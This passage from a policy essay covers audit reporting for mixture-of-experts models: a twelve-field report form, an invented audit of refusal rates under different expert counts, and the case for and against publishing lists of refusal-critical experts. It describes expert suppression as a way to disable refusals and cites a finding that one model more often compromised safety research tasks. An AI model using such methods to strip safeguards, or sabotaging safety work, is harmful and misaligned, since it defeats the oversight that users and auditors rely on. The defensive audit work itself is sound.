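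The missing routing entries have different consequences. METR was reviewing a fine-tuning plan, so a routing log would have been of little use to it. The model card also reports the released model's refusals. Hosts may run that model with other settings, so testing refusals with fewer experts per token would have given them information they need.

Documents for other models disclose very different things about routing:

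| Document | Date | Routing information |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 2025 | Numbers of layers, experts per layer and experts selected per token |
| OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* | 2025 | What the model router considered when choosing between whole models |
| *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* | 2026 | Numbers of shared, routed and active experts |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | Numbers of layers, shared and routed experts, and experts selected per token; the fixed rule in the first three layers |

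An auditor can use the expert counts for Qwen3, Hunyuan and DeepSeek to calculate coverage. According to the DeepSeek report, the model's first three layers choose experts by a fixed formula based only on the token. If the released code includes that formula, testers can work out which experts a prompt will reach in those layers before running it.

The GPT-5 card describes routing between a fast model and a reasoning model, rather than between experts within a model. This doesn't reveal whether either is an MoE model. If a developer keeps the architecture secret, the absence of expert-level tests from its safety documentation may mean only that the model has no experts. Outsiders may be unable to tell even with unusual access, given the limits on architecture details in METR's work at Anthropic.

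## What the audit report should record

The gpt-oss model card is detailed but leaves out how many harmful requests each test contained. Such gaps are easier to notice in a report with fixed fields, because missing information leaves a field blank.

### The fields

The last column shows whether any red-team report needs the field or only a report on a routed model.

| Field | What to record, and why | Who needs it |
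|---|---|---|
| Model version and architecture | The exact revision, with the numbers of layers, routed experts and shared experts. An expert's number may mean something else in another revision. | Any report; routing adds the expert counts |
| Serving configuration | Serving program, precision, system prompt, sampling settings, batching, expert capacity and experts per token. A change in any of them may change refusals. | Any report; routing adds capacity and experts per token |
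| Actors in scope | Whose behaviour the tests imitate. A result for someone with the weights may not apply to a customer. | Any report |
| Access level | What the testers could see and change, which limits what they could find. | Any report; routing adds router scores |
| Team and independence | Who tested, who paid, and who could edit the report. | Any report |
| Prompt sets and attempts | Number, type and language of the requests, and how often the testers sent each. More attempts find more failures. | Any report |
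| Routing measures | Expert coverage with its threshold, for prompts and replies separately. | Routing only |
| Experts tested and controls | How the testers chose experts, how many sets they tried, and what they compared them with. | Routing only |
| Scoring rule | The labels, the judge's error rates and the pass mark. | Any report |
| Results | Counts, denominators and intervals, so that readers can calculate other measures. | Any report |
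| Fixes and retests | What changed afterwards, and how the model did on new prompts. | Any report; routing adds tests on the old routes |
| What the team did not test | Untested conditions and the reason for each. | Any report; routing adds experts that no prompt reached |

Only two of the twelve fields are specific to routing, so an auditor of a dense model could leave those two blank and use the rest of the form.

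The report should record when the pass mark was set, because testers who choose it after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. OpenAI kept its thresholds for gpt-oss secret. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It accepts that new benchmarks make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers update their thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them.

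METR's review is also a good model for the independence field because it states its nondisclosure terms at the start. Readers can then judge how much the terms matter.

The prompt field should state whether the test requests could have been in the model's training data, since a model may refuse a request it was trained on and answer a new one. Attaching examples also helps. The EU Code of Practice, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has developers give the regulator at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection matters because a developer that picks its own examples will tend to pick flattering ones.

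### An invented report, filled in

In the invented audit below, a hosting company wants to cut the number of experts per token from 8 to 6 and hires an outside firm to test the change. The suppression results and coverage figures come from the invented examples in earlier sections.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and architecture | Example-30B, revision 3; 48 layers with 128 routed experts each; no shared experts |
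| Serving configuration | Serving program S, version 2.4; 16-bit weights; live system prompt and sampling settings; mixed batches of up to 32 requests; no capacity limit; 8 or 6 experts per token |
| Actors in scope | API customers without fine-tuning access; the host itself |
| Access level | Full weights and control of the settings, on a test copy |
| Team and independence | Six testers, paid by the host, which could correct factual errors but not veto findings |
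| Prompt sets and attempts | 300 harmful requests in English and Spanish, half of them jailbreaks, and 200 harmless ones that sound alarming; one attempt each per configuration; all written for this audit, and none used to rank experts |
| Routing measures | 5,990 of 6,144 experts reached at least once (97.5%) and 5,530 at least 100 times (90.0%); 5,222 at least 100 times on reply tokens (85.0%) |
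| Experts tested and controls | 20 experts, the largest of three set sizes; 19 control sets from the same layers |
| Scoring rule | Refused, answered or degraded, by an automated judge; on a hand-labelled sample of 400 replies it mistook 2% of refusals for answers and 4% of answers for refusals. Pass mark, set on 1 March: refusals may fall by no more than 5 points |
| Results | 8 experts per token: 276 of 300 refused (92%, interval 88–95%). 6 experts per token: 249 of 300 (83%, 78–87%). Suppressing the 20 experts at 8 per token: 213 of 300 (71%, 66–76%), against 261–279 for the controls |
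| Fixes and retests | The host kept 8 experts per token; on 300 new requests the model refused 274 (91%, 88–94%) |
| What the team did not test | Fine-tuned versions and 4-bit weights (outside the contract); other languages (no qualified readers); heavy load (no permission); the 154 experts that no prompt reached |

The cut to 6 experts removed 33 refusals and added 6, a net fall of 27 requests or 9 points. Because both runs used the same requests, the testers can calculate a paired interval from those two counts. The standard error is

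√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n = √(39 − 27² / 300) / 300 ≈ 0.020.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points, so the fall is probably between 5 and 13 points. The new setting fails, although the true fall could be close to the pass mark. A reader couldn't have worked this out from the two percentages alone.

The host could have written "The model was extensively red-teamed." That sentence would be true after one afternoon of testing or after a year of it, so no result could prove it wrong. To make it checkable, the writer has to add who tested which version, how much, under what settings, and what happened:

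"In March, six outside testers sent 300 harmful requests to revision 3 of the model. It refused 249 of them with 6 experts per token and 276 with 8. The testers did not try fine-tuned or 4-bit versions."

A customer can now ask the host how many experts per token it uses, and another team can repeat the test. The lower figure comes first so that readers don't miss it beneath a more reassuring one. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that the card did report declines in safety, but beneath a reassuring headline. In one, the UK's AI institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

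An audit report should mark which of its results an outsider could reproduce, and with what access. Simula also found that several of the card's strongest benchmark results depend on Anthropic's internal test software, private methods, large computing budgets, or settings that the public API doesn't offer. It considers this common across the industry. In the invented audit, if the auditors shared their requests, anyone with the weights could repeat the comparison of 8 and 6 experts.

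### Naming the experts that refusal depends on

The invented report gives the number of suppressed experts but doesn't list them. The hardest disclosure decision is whether to publish that short list, because people could use it to repair the model or to disable its refusals.

There is a good case for publishing everything, including the list of experts. Firms could try to leave those experts unchanged when fine-tuning the model and make sure to keep them when pruning it. Other researchers need the list to check the finding. The experiment proposed earlier to explain why two studies of Qwen3 disagree also requires knowing exactly which experts each study suppressed.

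Secrecy also delays an attacker only briefly. The ranking methods are already public, and one GPU could generate all the suppression replies in the laboratory's staffing plan in about 7 hours. An attacker could skip most of those replies because they belong to the control sets.

One argument for restricting the list is that nobody can withdraw it or the model's open weights after release, even if the list proves more useful to attackers than expected. A ready-made list also saves an attacker the skilled part of the work, which GPU-hours don't measure. The danger may be greater still when an attacker combines the list with other methods, as it was when Fayyaz and colleagues steered experts and used a jailbreak together.

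The arguments for publishing the list of expert numbers seem stronger for an ordinary open model, because fine-tuning already gives an attacker more than the list would. But most readers of a report can't use expert numbers, and the few who can are easy to identify. Restricting the list at first, with a date for release, therefore hinders defenders little.

The case for restricting the list is much stronger when a developer claims that its model resists fine-tuning, because the list may offer a way around the defence. It is also much stronger for a closed model, because outsiders can't use the list for research, but it would be useful to someone who stole the model. Auditors should also withhold lists of experts that make a model better at a dangerous subject. Such a list could give an attacker something that ordinary refusal removal doesn't, because removing refusals doesn't improve what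 a model knows.

### A public summary, a restricted annex and a regulator's file

Auditors can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by writing the report in three versions:

| Material | Public summary | Restricted annex | Regulator's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve fields, with counts and intervals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of experts tested, with results for controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer and expert numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
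| Harmful requests and replies | Descriptions only | Random samples | Random samples, more on request |
| Routing logs | No | Only for replication | On request |
| Architecture of a closed model | What the developer has published | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| A reason for each omission | Yes | Yes | Not needed if complete |

The annex is for the developer, for hosts and firms that adapt the model, and for researchers who plan to replicate the result. Recipients should agree in writing not to share it before the release date. Someone other than the developer should decide who qualifies, since a developer has a reason to refuse its critics. No version should contain material that is illegal to possess.

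Routing logs can reveal the text the model processed, so they need the same protection as that text. A replication team that has the weights and the requests can usually make its own logs, so the auditors may not have to share theirs.

Readers of the public summary have to trust that the annex contains the list the auditors tested. To help with this, the auditors can print a hash of the list in the summary. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can practically convert it back. Anyone who later receives the list can hash it again and compare the codes. Before hashing the list, the auditors should add a long random string to it and keep the string in the annex. Otherwise an outsider could work out a short list by hashing possible lists until one matched the code. If the list were one expert out of 6,144, this would take a fraction of a second.

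How much a regulator sees depends on what it may demand. Under the European code, developers give the EU's AI Office their model report without redactions, unless national security law requires some. The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, gives the state less access. The developer sends the state a redacted audit report. The state can request access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and material that affects security. An Illinois regulator might therefore never see the expert list unless the developer volunteers it.

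The Senate's version has a rule worth copying, which requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For an expert list, the public summary could read, "We have withheld the numbers of 20 experts until 1 September because the developer is retraining them."

### Telling hosts and downstream users

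A flaw in open weights usually affects companies that the auditors have never met. In the invented audit, every host that runs revision 3 with 6 experts per token may have the same problem. The notice to them can be short:

"Revision 3 of Example-30B refuses fewer harmful requests with 6 experts per token than with 8 (249 of 300, compared with 276). We ask that you return to 8 or test refusals yourself before continuing. We will publish this result on 30 April."

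This notice can go to every known host at once, since each can fix the problem by changing a setting. It can leave out the expert list. The delay before publication still matters, because an attacker who can't change the setting could still look for a host that uses it.

If only retraining can repair the flaw, the auditor should tell the developer first and agree with it on a date for telling others. Hosts should be told before that date if they can do something useful, such as adding a filter. Firms that fine-tuned the affected revision are the hardest to reach, because their copies may have new names. The developer can mark the revision as affected on its download page and list the later revisions that fix it. The auditor should settle these arrangements in the contract before testing, since a confidentiality clause could otherwise stop it from warning anyone except its client.

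Existing channels for reporting flaws are poorly suited to this task. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

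Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the user's location. Most forms have a dedicated field only for the model's name. An auditor reporting a routing flaw should add the serving configuration, in a free-text box if necessary. Otherwise, a developer that tests with 8 experts per token may fail to reproduce a flaw found with a different number and close the report. The report should also state whether the flaw is already public. Recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the surveyed forms include the question.

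Longpre and colleagues built a system that prepares one report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. It has six required fields. By default it stores nothing on its server, which reduces the risk of creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. It doesn't yet format reports for regulators. The researchers also leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning, or through services built on another company's model, to future work. Routing flaws in open weights will often spread in these ways.

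Legal deadlines for reporting incidents won't usually help either. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours and California gives them 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the Senate's version of the Illinois act, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or large-scale damage, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control. The European code's deadlines of 2 to 15 days also apply to serious incidents. A test in which refusals fall from 276 to 249 wouldn't trigger any of these deadlines.

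### What laws and standards require

None of the rules below mentions routing or expert-level tests in its reporting provisions, but some have fields where an auditor or developer could report such evidence.

| Rule | Main dates | Closest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, model report | Underlying law applies from 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Architecture, evaluation methods and results, sample outputs |
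| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; annual audits from 1 January 2028 | Audit of whether a developer follows the act and its own safety framework |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Annual reports by designated verifiers on their methods |
| California AB 1405 | Signed into law in September 2026; registration required from 1 January 2029 | Audit report that lists its own limits and gaps in access |

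The European code comes closest to setting out what a report should record, although developers can comply with the law in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory's model report contains a high-level description of the architecture, all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests. The AI Office can also request a detailed description of the architecture, which developers keep for at least 10 years after release. For an MoE model, this description would presumably include the number of experts and how the router selects them.

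Signatories also state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer hold. A developer could state here that its refusal results assume at least 8 experts per token. If new evidence materially undermined the argument, the developer would have to update the report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days after the update is confirmed. The code doesn't require anyone to measure whether refusals depend on the number of experts, so a developer that never tested this would have no such condition to report.

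Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier models and the first to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). In the Senate's version, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed the act, assesses its internal controls, lists the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and explains the method. Because the audits concern compliance, they would cover routing only if the developer's own safety framework promised to test it. A promise to test refusals under every serving configuration would be specific enough for the auditor to check.

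Developers in Illinois also publish a report with each new model. The basic items in the Senate's version include languages, intended uses and restrictions, but not architecture. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of any third-party involvement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that these summaries must be machine-readable so that others can verify the claims. If developers published the twelve fields in this form, software could compare refusal counts across models, which it could not do with a phrase like "extensively red-teamed".

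New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It probably doesn't require routing evidence either, since DLA Piper describes the Illinois, New York and California transparency laws as very similar apart from the audits. Neither New York nor California requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

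California has begun to regulate AI auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. It does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive. A vague audit report could therefore matter in court.

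AB 1405 has the most useful provisions on report contents. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must describe the scope, the results and their basis, and, where appropriate, measures to address each deficiency. The auditor must also list any matters within the scope that were not assessed, and any material gaps in evidence or access. If a company denied a routing log to an auditor hired to test a model's refusals under this law, the auditor might therefore have to report that. The law covers audits of the controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary red-team exercise may fall outside it.

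Under the act's independence rules, an auditor may not evaluate a system that it materially designed or built for the same client. A firm that builds a developer's interface for suppressing experts therefore could not audit that interface.

Voluntary standards cover testing in more detail but are narrower in subject. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) presents a checklist for reporting evaluations of dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. Its designers tested the wording by scoring existing model reports, giving each criterion 1 point, half a point or none. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied the checklist to three frontier model reports from spring 2025, partly to learn which recommendations are hard to follow.

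An auditor could grade the twelve fields in the same way, giving half a point for a refusal rate that lacks a denominator. The auditor should list the grades separately instead of adding them up, because a report with no scoring rule could still total 11 out of 12. AB 1405 may give NIST's general drafts on evaluation some influence, because it requires registered auditors to tell the state which standards they apply and mentions NIST's as an example.

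Even a law that required expert-level evidence might miss many MoE models, because the thresholds are based on training computation. The Illinois threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and training is usually estimated to take about six operations per active parameter for each token. A model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after about 340 trillion tokens, while a dense model with the same total of 1.6 trillion parameters would reach it after about 10 trillion. The Illinois duties also apply to companies that train such models, so a host that only serves one can cut the number of experts per token without reporting anything.
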